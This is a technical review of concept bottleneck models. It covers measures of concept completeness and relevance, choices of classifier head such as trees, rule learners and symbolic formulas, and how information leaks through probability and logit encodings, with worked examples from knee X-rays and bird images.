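The same formula works for a dataset, using the accuracy of a head trained on the concept labels in the numerator and that of an end-to-end model in the denominator. If the input allows perfect accuracy, the majority task with a missing label scores (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Subtracting chance accuracy makes the score 0 when predicting from the concepts is no more accurate than guessing.

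Yeh and colleagues extend the "exactly one of the two" rule to m independent concepts, each present half the time. The answer is 1 when an odd number of them are present. With m − 1 labels, a head predicts no better than chance, and η is 0. Adding the last label raises η to 1. A builder who stops adding labels when η no longer improves would stop too early on a task like this.

Havasi and colleagues object that accuracy can miss relevant information. Suppose that half of all knees have a bone spur, that doctors refer only patients with a spur, and that the X-ray also shows whether the spur is large or small. Doctors refer 90% of patients with large spurs and 60% of those with small ones, and the two sizes are equally common. The labels record only whether a spur is present. The best guess for anyone with a spur is "refer", whatever its size, so the labels and the full image both allow 87.5%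 accuracy and η is 1. Yet the size matters to anyone who wants a reliable probability. (The numbers are invented.)

Their own score is a ratio of mutual information:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

The denominator is the information that the concepts and the input provide together, so C equals 1 only if the input adds no information beyond the concepts. In the spur example, the labels alone provide about 0.549 bits and the labels and image together provide about 0.594 bits, so C is about 0.92.

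To estimate C, Havasi and colleagues train a hard model with a side channel of unlabelled binary values, which can carry information that the concepts miss. They then calculate the average log-probability the model gives to the correct answers in two conditions. In the first, the side channel's values come from the input. In the second, a small network predicts them from the concepts, so they add no information beyond the concepts. Adding the entropy H(y) to the average log-probability estimates the information about y in each condition. For the majority task with independent concepts, H(y) is 1 bit. An ideal model has an average log-probability of 0 in the first condition and −0.5 in the second, so C = (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0) = 0.5. If the side channel learns poorly, the two conditions give similar results and C is misleadingly close to 1.

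The team tried this on hospital records, training models to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 that flags patients who may be getting worse. The score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as three for severely low blood pressure. They defined 22 concepts from the scoring rules, so the full set was complete by design. They divided the concepts into five groups, one for each vital sign, and trained models on one group, then two, and so on. C rose towards 1 as they added groups and reached it with all five.

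On CUB, C reached 1 while the head's accuracy on true labels was still rising. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to attributes that help identify a species but are hidden in the photograph, such as the colour of a belly that faces away from the camera. Once the photograph adds no information beyond the labels, C stays at 1, even if more labels would raise the head's accuracy. Those extra labels are useful only if a person can supply their values, because the encoder can't predict them from the photograph.

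Other measures need a trained concept-based model. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) evaluates a set of concepts by how close task accuracy gets to 100% as more of them are corrected, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures completeness by deleting concepts from a trained model and restoring them. These checks can catch problems that appear during training, but by then the computation for training has already been done. A disappointing result is also harder to interpret, because the X-ray experiments showed that corrections can fail to help when the concept weight is low, even if the concepts are good.

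### Checking relevance before labelling

All the tests so far require concept labels for at least a sample of the data. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a measure that needs only images and a list of candidate concepts. It uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can score how well a phrase matches an image. The steps are:

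1. Score every concept against every image and standardise the scores.
2. Keep the 100 highest-scoring concepts for each image.
3. Convert their scores into positive shares p₁, …, p₁₀₀ that add up to 1, using the softmax function, which gives higher scores larger shares.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and average it over the images.

If all 100 concepts match an image equally well, the entropy is ln 100, or about 4.61. If a few stand out, the entropy is lower, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign that the concepts suit the images. A second version first averages the scores over all images of a class, so it favours concepts typical of whole classes.

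The team compared relevant concepts with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law and with strings of random letters. The relevant concepts were human-chosen attributes for CUB and descriptions written by GPT-3 for ImageNet100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. These are some of the results for the version without class averages, where lower is better:

| Images | Vision-language model | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
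|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| ImageNet100 | FLAIR | 4.545 | 4.511 | 4.565 |
| CUB | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| CUB | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |

With SAIL, the relevant concepts clearly score best. With CLIP, words about Roman law score better on bird photographs than the bird attributes do, and the class-averaged version gives the same ranking. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the measure is reliable across the four vision-language models they tried, but these results don't support that conclusion. They also warn that no single threshold works for all four models. Before relying on the measure, a builder should check that it ranks an obviously irrelevant list of concepts below a sensible one when used with the chosen vision-language model.

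The team also used the measure to clean up a list of 75% CUB attributes and 25% random strings. They repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that random strings made up 17.9% of the removed concepts, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. The improvement is small, and the 13.7% figure is puzzling because random removal should pick random strings about 25% of the time.

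Even when the measure works well, it tests only whether concepts are relevant, and a list of relevant concepts can still be insufficient. In the majority task, the first two concepts can produce a low entropy if they are easy to see, even when the third is missing. The measure is more useful for discarding bad candidate concepts before paying for labels. The head-based test can then show, on a labelled sample, whether the remaining concepts are enough.

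### When biopsy labels omit metastases

Suppose a hospital wants a model that recommends cancer treatment from images of biopsies. Pathologists have labelled the shape of the cells, how quickly they are dividing and the type of tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread to other organs, but no label records these metastases. On the true labels, the linear and flexible heads both score about 70%. What the hospital should do next depends on the end-to-end model. (All the scores here are invented.)

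If the end-to-end model scores 85%, the images contain predictive information that the labels leave out. The hospital should add a label for metastases, taken from scans or patient records, and repeat the test. If the best head now scores at least as well as the end-to-end model, training an encoder makes sense. Without the new label, joint training could cause the encoder to encode signs of metastases in the value for "cell shape". A pathologist who corrected the cell shape would then erase those signs and might accidentally change the recommended treatment.

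If the end-to-end model scores only 71%, the biopsy images probably contain little information about metastases. A new label would raise the head's score on true labels, but the encoder could not predict that label from the biopsy. The information has to come from another source, such as a scan given to the model as a second input or a doctor who enters the value by hand. If no such source is available, the hospital should stop, because switching to an end-to-end model would not supply the missing information.

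The hardest case is when the images contain useful clues but the hospital can't get labels for metastases. A model restricted to the existing concepts would ignore those clues or pass them to the head through leakage, which is a good reason not to build such a model. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that giving up on concept-based models whenever labels are incomplete would rule out most real uses, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every important concept in advance. He favours designs that let the missing information reach the head and prevent corrections from erasing it. Such a model might recommend the right treatment more often, but doctors could not see or correct its estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

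## Choosing a classifier head when a linear layer falls short

Suppose a model has to flag knees that have worn unevenly. Its two concepts record whether the joint space is narrow on the inner side (c₁) and on the outer side (c₂), and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is present. A linear head multiplies each concept by a weight, adds a constant b and answers 1 if the total is above 0. To get every knee right, it would have to meet four conditions:

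- Neither side narrow: b ≤ 0
- Only the inner side narrow: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the outer side narrow: w₂ + b > 0
- Both sides narrow: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both hold, so the head gets at least one combination wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most 75% when all four combinations are equally common. An OR head reaches that limit, failing only when both sides are narrow.

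A two-level decision tree gets all four cases right. It splits on the inner side first. If that side is narrow, the tree outputs 1 when the outer side is normal. Otherwise, it outputs 1 when the outer side is narrow. A linear head could also get all four right if the builder gave it the product c₁c₂ as a third input, because c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ equals the right answer in every case. But the builder would have to know which product to add, and the 112 bird attributes form 6,216 pairs.

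### How the encoder makes up for a simple head

In joint training, the encoder can learn to compensate for a head that is too simple. Suppose the head adds the two predicted probabilities and answers 1 if the sum exceeds 1.3. The encoder could then learn these values (invented for illustration):

| Narrow side | Right answer | Encoder's values | Model's answer | Answer after entering the true values |
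|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inner | 1 | 1 and 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Outer | 1 | 0.4 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Concept accuracy and task accuracy are both perfect, since every probability is on the correct side of 0.5. But each probability also depends on the other side of the knee, which is leakage. A radiologist who enters the true values removes that extra information, and three of the four answers become wrong.

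Parisini and colleagues looked for this effect in soft models with linear heads. They took three synthetic datasets whose tasks a linear head can learn, then made a harder version of each by adding products of concepts to the rule for the answer. They trained models at a low, a medium and a high concept weight λ, which gave nine comparisons. In seven of these, the model for the harder task had more leakage, and a high λ was generally not enough to prevent it.

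The result on one of the altered tasks needs caution. As printed, the task's answer is 1 when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2. Since c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂ equals 1 whenever at least one of the first two concepts is present, the rule reduces to c₃ AND (c₁ OR c₂). A linear head can compute this exactly by testing whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ exceeds 2.5, yet the reported score for a linear head on the true labels is only 0.687. Either the experiment used a different rule from the printed one or the head did not train properly. The other six comparisons do not depend on this rule. They cover two tasks that use images of simple shapes, on which linear heads scored 0.807 and 0.859 on the true labels.

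The weakness of a simple head may also go unnoticed until someone corrects the concepts, as happened with the linear head for knee X-rays. If a linear head does poorly on true concept labels, the builder needs a different kind of head, and people can still interpret several of the alternatives.

### Sparse weights and decision trees

A sparse linear head is a linear head trained with a penalty on the size of its weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. Each remaining weight times its concept value is that concept's contribution to the score. If "striped breast" has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5 for a species, it adds 1.2 to that species' score. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) gives being able to read contributions this way as the main advantage of linear combinations. The Label-free CBM, which gets its concept labels from another model, uses a sparse linear head (*Latent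 Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). The weights are the same for every input, so a person can inspect the whole head before anyone uses it. However, sparsity only reduces the number of weights to inspect, and a sparse head still can't detect uneven wear.

A decision tree suits combinations of concepts because the effect of one concept can depend on the answers to earlier questions. To explain a single prediction, a person follows one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. *ConceptTree* (2026), which uses a tree to choose a robot arm's next action, compares the tree with a sparse linear head on the same concepts. The linear head had 95 to 152 nonzero weights in total, or roughly 15 to 17 for each action. The paper concludes that the tree is easier to read, although it counts only the concepts on the paths the tree used, but every nonzero weight in the linear head. It would be fairer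 to compare a path with the weights for one action.

Trees can be hard to train on the same tasks where linear heads fail. The standard algorithm, CART, adds one question at a time, choosing the one that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. For uneven wear, knowing only about the inner side leaves the answer at 50:50, so the correct first question reduces uncertainty no more than an irrelevant one. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) compared CART with an algorithm that searches over whole trees. The search did better on three small benchmark problems of this type, but it ran out of memory on the two largest of the 20 datasets. On the remaining 15, the two methods' average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. CART is a reasonable first choice, but if it fails, a small tree might still work.

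A tree also needs at least one leaf for each class it can predict. With at most eight yes-or-no questions on any path, it has up to 256 leaves, just enough for the 200 species in CUB. Schwartz and colleagues keep the tree small by passing difficult cases to an end-to-end model. Suppose 100 training examples reach a leaf, and the leaf's most common answer is wrong for 20 of them, while the end-to-end model is wrong for 5. If each example passed on counts as a tenth of an error, passing on all 100 counts as 5 + 10 = 15 errors. This is fewer than the leaf's 20, so the examples are passed on. If each counts as a fifth of an error, the total is 5 + 20 = 25, and the leaf's answer is used instead.

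On CUB, this combination matched a soft model whose neural head has about 60,000 parameters, and the tree classified 57% of the photographs. All photographs that follow the same path to one of the tree's predictions get the same class, so the path fully explains the prediction in terms of the predicted concepts. The other 43% are classified by a network that takes only pixels as input, so correcting a concept changes the prediction only if it moves the photograph to a different leaf.

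*Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes a compromise between a tree and a linear head. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts and its own linear weights, which give a probability for each branch. If a photograph has a 0.9 probability of taking the first branch towards a species and 0.8 of taking the second, the species has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Ordinary gradient training can fit all these weights together, which it can't do for a tree of yes-or-no questions.

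### Rules from a learned memory

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, built a head that learns a list of logic rules and picks one for each input. Their Concept-based Memory Reasoner gives every concept one of three roles in a rule: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant. Two rules cover uneven wear: "inner side narrow and outer side not", and "outer side narrow and inner side not". The model makes a prediction in three steps:

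1. The concept encoder predicts a probability for each concept.
2. A separate neural network, the selector, looks at the raw input and gives each rule a probability of being the right one to apply.
3. The head evaluates each rule on the concept probabilities and averages the results, weighted by the selector's probabilities.

Suppose the encoder gives a probability of 0.9 for narrowing on the inner side and 0.2 on the outer side. The first rule then evaluates to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the selector gives the rules 0.95 and 0.05, the probability of uneven wear is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.685.

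Logic rules normally can't be adjusted gradually, so during training each concept has a probability for each of its three possible roles in a rule. After training, the model keeps only the most likely role. An extra term in the training objective favours rules that describe typical positive examples. Each concept contributes a factor of 1 if the rule agrees with the example, 0 if the two conflict and 0.5 if the concept is irrelevant to the rule. A rule therefore scores best when it includes the concepts that stay the same across its examples and leaves out those that vary.

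The team compared heads on several datasets, giving every head binary concept values. In one task the model adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts identify the digits. The team then removed the labels for 0 and 1, which left the concepts incomplete. The concepts are also incomplete for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to predict wavy hair, black hair and sex. Scores are the percentage of examples for which all outputs are correct.

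| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums, two labels removed | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Decision tree | 96.7 | 77.6 | 49.6 |
| Neural head | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 |
| Memory Reasoner | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 |
| End-to-end model | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 |

The linear head fails at sums for the same reason it fails at uneven wear. The pairs 0 + 8 and 1 + 7 add up to 8, while 0 + 7 and 1 + 8 do not, but both sets contain the same digits in the same positions. With complete labels, the tree and the neural head do about as well as the Memory Reasoner, so the Memory Reasoner's main advantage there is that people can read and edit its rules. It found all the correct rules for the sums in every run. When the team deliberately gave it too few rules and added correct ones by hand halfway through training, it learned to use the added rules and corrected those it had already learned.

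### What the rule selector hides

When labels are missing, the Memory Reasoner's advantage comes from the selector, which receives the raw input. Debot and colleagues prove that their model can match any yes-or-no classifier, whatever its concepts. Their proof needs only three rules: "always true", "every concept is present" and "every concept is absent". The selector can produce a 1 by selecting the first rule, or a 0 by selecting whichever of the other two is false for that input. The selector alone then determines every answer, and the rules explain nothing. The team's extra training term discourages such rules but does not prevent them.

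In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) therefore classify the selector as a side channel. To measure how much a model depends on it, they replace the selector's probabilities for each input with fixed ones, such as their averages over the training data, and count how many answers stay the same.

Even good rules guarantee an answer only when they all agree. If a knee is narrow only on the inner side, the first rule for uneven wear holds, but the selector may pick the second and answer 0. The rules guarantee an answer of 1 only when every rule holds, and no knee can satisfy both rules for uneven wear. They guarantee an answer of 0 when every rule fails, as these two do when both sides are narrow. Debot and colleagues confirmed in this way that one of their CelebA models never predicts wavy hair for someone it has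 labelled bald.

Long rules are fragile because one wrong concept makes the whole rule false. If each of 112 concepts is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, all 112 are right for only 0.97¹¹² ≈ 3% of inputs. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) reports that rule-based heads, including the Memory Reasoner, had error rates near 100% on CUB and on another dataset with more than 100 concepts. The training term may add to the problem on CUB. The voted labels give all photographs of a species the same attributes, so the term favours rules that mention all 112 concepts.

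De Santis and colleagues keep the selector but let it choose among a few linear heads or formulas instead of rules. Two linear heads are enough for uneven wear. One outputs c₁ when the outer side is normal, and the other outputs 1 − c₁ when it is narrow. A linear head sums the contributions of its concepts, so a single wrong concept usually does less harm than it would in a rule, and these models remained accurate with long concept lists. Using several heads helped most when concepts were missing or when the rule varied between inputs. The selector is still a neural network that people cannot interpret, as the team acknowledges. Another successor, *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), also uses learned rules to predict some concepts from others.

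### Two linear layers in a row

A linear head can also cause trouble when it is flexible enough for the task. Many recent models take a finished image network, whose output is a list of features z, and add a linear concept layer and a linear head. If the matrices W_c and W_f hold the weights of these two layers, the scores for the answers are

W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z = Wz.

The two layers are equivalent to a single linear classifier on the image features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

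Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best classifier uses the score 3z₁ + z₂. If the concept scores are z₁ + z₂ for "wing" and z₁ − z₂ for "beak", the head can reproduce this score with weights of 2 and 1. If we replace the concepts with two meaningless strings whose scores are z₁ + 2z₂ and z₁, weights of 0.5 and 2.5 give the same answer for every image, so the names make no difference to the accuracy.

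This works only if the concept scores are varied enough. With "wing" as the only concept, the head could produce only multiples of z₁ + z₂. Tapli and colleagues' claim that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the concept set is therefore too broad, although it is a good approximation for lists of thousands of concepts like theirs. On ImageNet100, their linear models reached over 85% accuracy with random strings as concepts, and using relevant concepts instead made almost no difference.

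Tapli and colleagues address this by making the concept encoder non-linear. It has two linear layers separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Their abstract places the non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier, but the method puts it inside the encoder. With the non-linear encoder, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points.

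The change also made the model less accurate with relevant concepts. The team recovered some of the loss through distillation, in which the head also learns to imitate a linear classifier trained directly on the image features:

| Model with relevant concepts | Accuracy on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|
| Linear encoder | 87.96% |
| Linear encoder with distillation | 90.37% |
| Non-linear encoder | 82.27% |
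| Non-linear encoder with distillation | 85.56% |

The linear classifier that served as the teacher reached 91.30%.

The remedy is only partial. With meaningless concepts, accuracy drops 25 points from about 85% but is still around 60%, while guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. The encoder's last layer and the head are still two linear layers in a row, so together they are equivalent to one linear classifier on the ReLU's outputs. The concept list matters more than before because the encoder learned those outputs by predicting concept scores. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models still need testing for leakage. Retraining with random strings is a useful check on any model of this kind, because if accuracy barely changes, the concept names do not explain the answers.

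### Ease of reading against fit

Debot and Marra distinguish between a readable function and readable inputs. A neural head that receives only concepts has readable inputs, but nobody can follow how it combines them. A linear head with a side channel is a readable function, but the side channel has no agreed meaning. If the task is to detect whether exactly one of two concepts is present, the concepts determine the answer, but a linear head can't compute it from them alone. Choosing the simpler head then makes the whole model harder to understand, because the head has to use the side channel.

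*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025) keeps a neural head but gives it only a few concepts at a time. One network picks concepts that support the right answer, another picks misleading ones, and the head is trained to answer correctly from the first selection and not be misled by the second. A user can see which concepts the head received, but not how it combined them.

Sometimes a head can be both short and accurate. De Santis and colleagues trained models to predict a pendulum's horizontal position from an image, and then searched for formulas to replace their neural heads. The user chooses which operations the formulas may contain and can change that choice without retraining the encoder. Size here is the number of symbols and constants in the head:

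| Head | Average error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 0.46 | 706 |
| Formula with + and − | 3.80 | 3 |
| Formula with +, − and × | 2.12 | about 19 |
| Formula with a wider set, including sine | 0.46 | 6 |

The position depends on the sine of the pendulum's angle θ, and the search found the formula 8 sin θ + 10. This formula is as accurate as the neural networks and much shorter, but a reader must know what a sine is to understand it. Formulas without a sine were either very inaccurate or both longer and less accurate.

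A builder can start with the simplest head that comes close to a neural head's accuracy on the true concept labels, trying a linear layer with added products of concepts, a small tree or a few linear heads before giving up on readability. If only a neural head is accurate enough and the concepts are binary and few, a program can still check it fully by running it on every combination of concepts and listing the outputs. This is impossible with as many concepts as CUB has, so the form of the head matters much more there.

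## Choosing between binary, probability and logit encodings

A model can predict every concept correctly and still pass other information to its head. The rule y = c₁ OR c₂ is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose the four kinds of knee are equally common, and joint training has produced an encoder with these values for "bone spur" (invented for illustration):

| Knee | True value of "bone spur" | Right answer | Encoder's probability |
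|---|---|---|---|
| No spur, normal joint space | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No spur, narrowed joint space | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Spur, normal joint space | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Spur, narrowed joint space | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Every probability is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the probability also reveals the referral decision, because 0.1 always means "no" and anything higher means "yes". A head that refers whenever the value exceeds 0.25 is always right without using the joint space.

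A radiologist now looks at the second knee, agrees that there is no spur, and sets the value to 0. The answer changes from "refer" to "don't refer", which is wrong, even though the radiologist only confirmed the model's prediction.

The true label for "bone spur" provides 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of information about the answer, a share of 0.384. The encoder's value provides all 0.811 bits, a share of 1. This concept's leakage score is the difference between these shares, 1 − 0.384 = 0.616.

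### How leakage came to light

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) trained joint models on knee X-rays, each with only one of the ten concepts. With the tenth concept, the joint model had an error of 0.44 grades, almost as low as the 0.42 reached with all ten. A head trained on the true ratings for that concept had an error of 0.80. The true rating can't hold enough information about the grade to explain the lower error, so the encoder must have put something else into the value.

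The sequential and independent models had errors of 0.75 and 0.79 with the same concept, close to the head's 0.80. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore blamed joint training and suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice.

Training the encoder separately does not prevent leakage, however. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were 0 for every image, so they carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network then learned to predict odd or even from the encoder's probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

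The encoder was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. But its probabilities still varied slightly with the shape of the digit, which is related to whether the digit is odd, and the second network learned to use these variations. Joint training adds an incentive to leak information, but even without it, any encoding with enough capacity can carry information that the encoder picked up by accident.

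### Two leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing learned concept values with true ones. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) asks how much more the learned value reveals about the answer:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

This calculation gave 0.616. Dividing by H(y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

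The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the encoder treats "narrowed joint space" the same way as "bone spur": it outputs 0.1 if the answer is 0, 0.4 if only the spur is present, and 0.9 if the joint space is narrowed. The four kinds of knee then have the value pairs (0.1, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9), (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.9). Each value alone has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has 2 bits, so the two values share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. The true concepts are independent, so they share 0 bits, and the ICL is 1/1.5 − 0 ≈ 0.667.

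Interconcept leakage also occurs when no labels are missing. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a model on the majority-of-three task, using independent concepts and labels for all three. They then predicted each concept from the values meant for the other two, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On real data, Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from nearest neighbours. For each of N test examples, the method finds the distance to the k-th nearest other example when it compares ĉ and y together (they use k = 3). It then counts how many examples lie within that distance on ĉ alone, n₁, and on y alone, n₂. The estimate is

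I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If ĉ and y are unrelated, many examples are close on one of them without being close on both. The counts are then large and the estimate is near 0.

A negative difference counts as 0 in both scores, because Parisini and colleagues take it as a sign of a poorly learned concept. This can hide leakage, since a value that has lost some information about its own concept and gained other information about the answer may score 0.

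*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) proposes a different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the answer that the learned values add once all the true labels are known. One classifier is trained to predict the answer from the true labels, and another to predict it from the true labels and the learned values together. The estimate is the second classifier's improvement in average log-probability over the first. On synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as they should, most reliably when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

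In the referral example, the true labels determine the answer when both concepts are labelled, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 0, but the CTL for "bone spur" is 0.616. If "bone spur" were the only label, their measure would be 0.5 bits. Their measure detects information that is missing from the whole set of labels, whereas the CTL also detects information stored under the wrong concept. Someone who plans to correct individual concepts needs to know about both kinds.

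### Equal accuracy, unequal corrections

Leakage matters most when a person corrects the concepts, so Parisini and colleagues checked their leakage scores against the effect of corrections. They trained a separate head on the true concept labels, then corrected every concept in the finished model and subtracted its accuracy from that of the separate head. The difference is the accuracy lost to leakage, and it excludes errors that occur because the head is too simple. In the referral example, the corrected model is wrong about the second kind of knee, so it scores 75% while the separate head scores 100%, a loss of 25 percentage points.

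They picked three pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy:

| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Majority of three | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Solid shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
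| Solid shapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

In the last pair, both models predict every concept and answer correctly, but correcting the concepts ruins one model's answers. In all three pairs, the CTL and ICL identified the model with more leakage. The team chose the pairs to make this point, so they show that accuracy can miss severe leakage but not how often it does. In the first pair, part of the logit model's loss might also come from the numbers that represent "present" and "absent".

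A broader test of many soft and logit models on eight datasets measured how closely each score correlated with the accuracy lost. It included an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS). Computing OIS requires training a small network for every ordered pair of concepts to predict one concept's true value from the other's learned value, which means 12,432 networks for 112 bird attributes.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
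|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Flat shapes | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Solid shapes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The other three datasets are versions of the first three with more closely related concepts. The CTL beat the OIS on all eight datasets. Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores beat the OIS on all eight, but the OIS was slightly ahead of the ICL on three. The OIS also varied a lot when they recalculated it for the same model, and it was well above 0 even for hard models. The CTL is the most useful of the three scores, though its correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions means it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation there.

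A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts to make predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000 for the ECBM, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The ECBM scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept values can be free of leaked information without affecting the prediction.

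Correcting every concept is also an unrealistic test, since few people would check 50 attributes of one bird. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, corrected concepts one at a time in CUB models that had a side channel. They had trained the models to do well once every concept was correct, and full correction lowered the loss on the answer on average. But in 91.2% of the correction sequences they sampled, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. The rises were small, with the worst point in a model averaging 0.0054, but they are a reason to test partial corrections as well as complete ones.

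### Why logits leak more than probabilities

A logit and its probability contain the same information in theory, since each determines the other, but they differ in how easily a head can use it.

Two X-rays without a bone spur might have logits of −5 and −9 for that concept. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.0067 and 0.0001, so both predictions are confident and correct. If a linear head receives the logits, an ordinary weight can turn the difference of 4 into a different answer. The probabilities differ by only 0.0066, so a head that receives them would need a weight about 600 times larger to get the same effect.

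The concept loss does little to reduce the gap. For an absent concept it is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.0067 for the first X-ray and 0.0001 for the second. The encoder can therefore store a large signal in the logits while barely increasing the loss. To store a usefully large signal in a probability, it usually has to move the probability noticeably away from 0 or 1, which the concept loss penalises.

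Mahinpei and colleagues saw the effect of bounded outputs in a small synthetic task where the true concept labels allowed an accuracy of 74.5%. A sequential model reached 95.9% when its encoder's outputs were unbounded, and 89.5% when a sigmoid function limited them to between 0 and 1. Both accuracies are far above 74.5%, so the sigmoid reduced the leakage without stopping it.

Parisini and colleagues found the same order in jointly trained models. The lowest achievable leakage was higher for logit models than for soft ones on every dataset. When λ was low, the two encodings leaked about equally, so switching from logits to probabilities helps only if training also gives the concept labels enough weight. They consider logits too expressive for yes-or-no concepts but reasonable for concepts measured on a continuous scale, where an unbounded number has a natural meaning.

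### What binary values prevent and what they cost

Rounding removes the differences that leaked information in the first example, because 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0. For hard models with independent training, Parisini and colleagues' CTL and ICL scores did not differ significantly from 0 on any dataset they tested.

They treat this as true by definition, which is slightly too strong. A hard encoder that labelled every narrowed joint as a bone spur would output 1 exactly when the answer is 1, and its CTL would again be 0.616, but its concept accuracy would be only 75%. When the encoding is binary, extra information can enter only through wrong concept predictions, which are easy to detect. Independent training also doesn't reward the encoder for mistakes that help the head.

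Tests with useless labels support this. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses two datasets whose concept labels carry no information about the answer. Soft models were still highly accurate on them, while the accuracy of hard models fell to about 50%, as it should with such labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffled the concept labels before training. Hard models then did little or no better than guessing, while the Label-free CBM, whose head takes continuous scores as input, was almost as accurate as with the real labels. Any builder can run this test without estimating mutual information.

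Binary values can still be predictive for reasons unrelated to their names, so even without leakage, good accuracy is no evidence that the concepts mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues made up concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images and recording which side each image fell on. A network classified digits as odd or even with 78.3% accuracy from the true values of 100 such concepts, and with 92.4% accuracy from the encoder's probabilities. Only the 14.1-point difference counts as leakage, because the true values account for the 78.3%.

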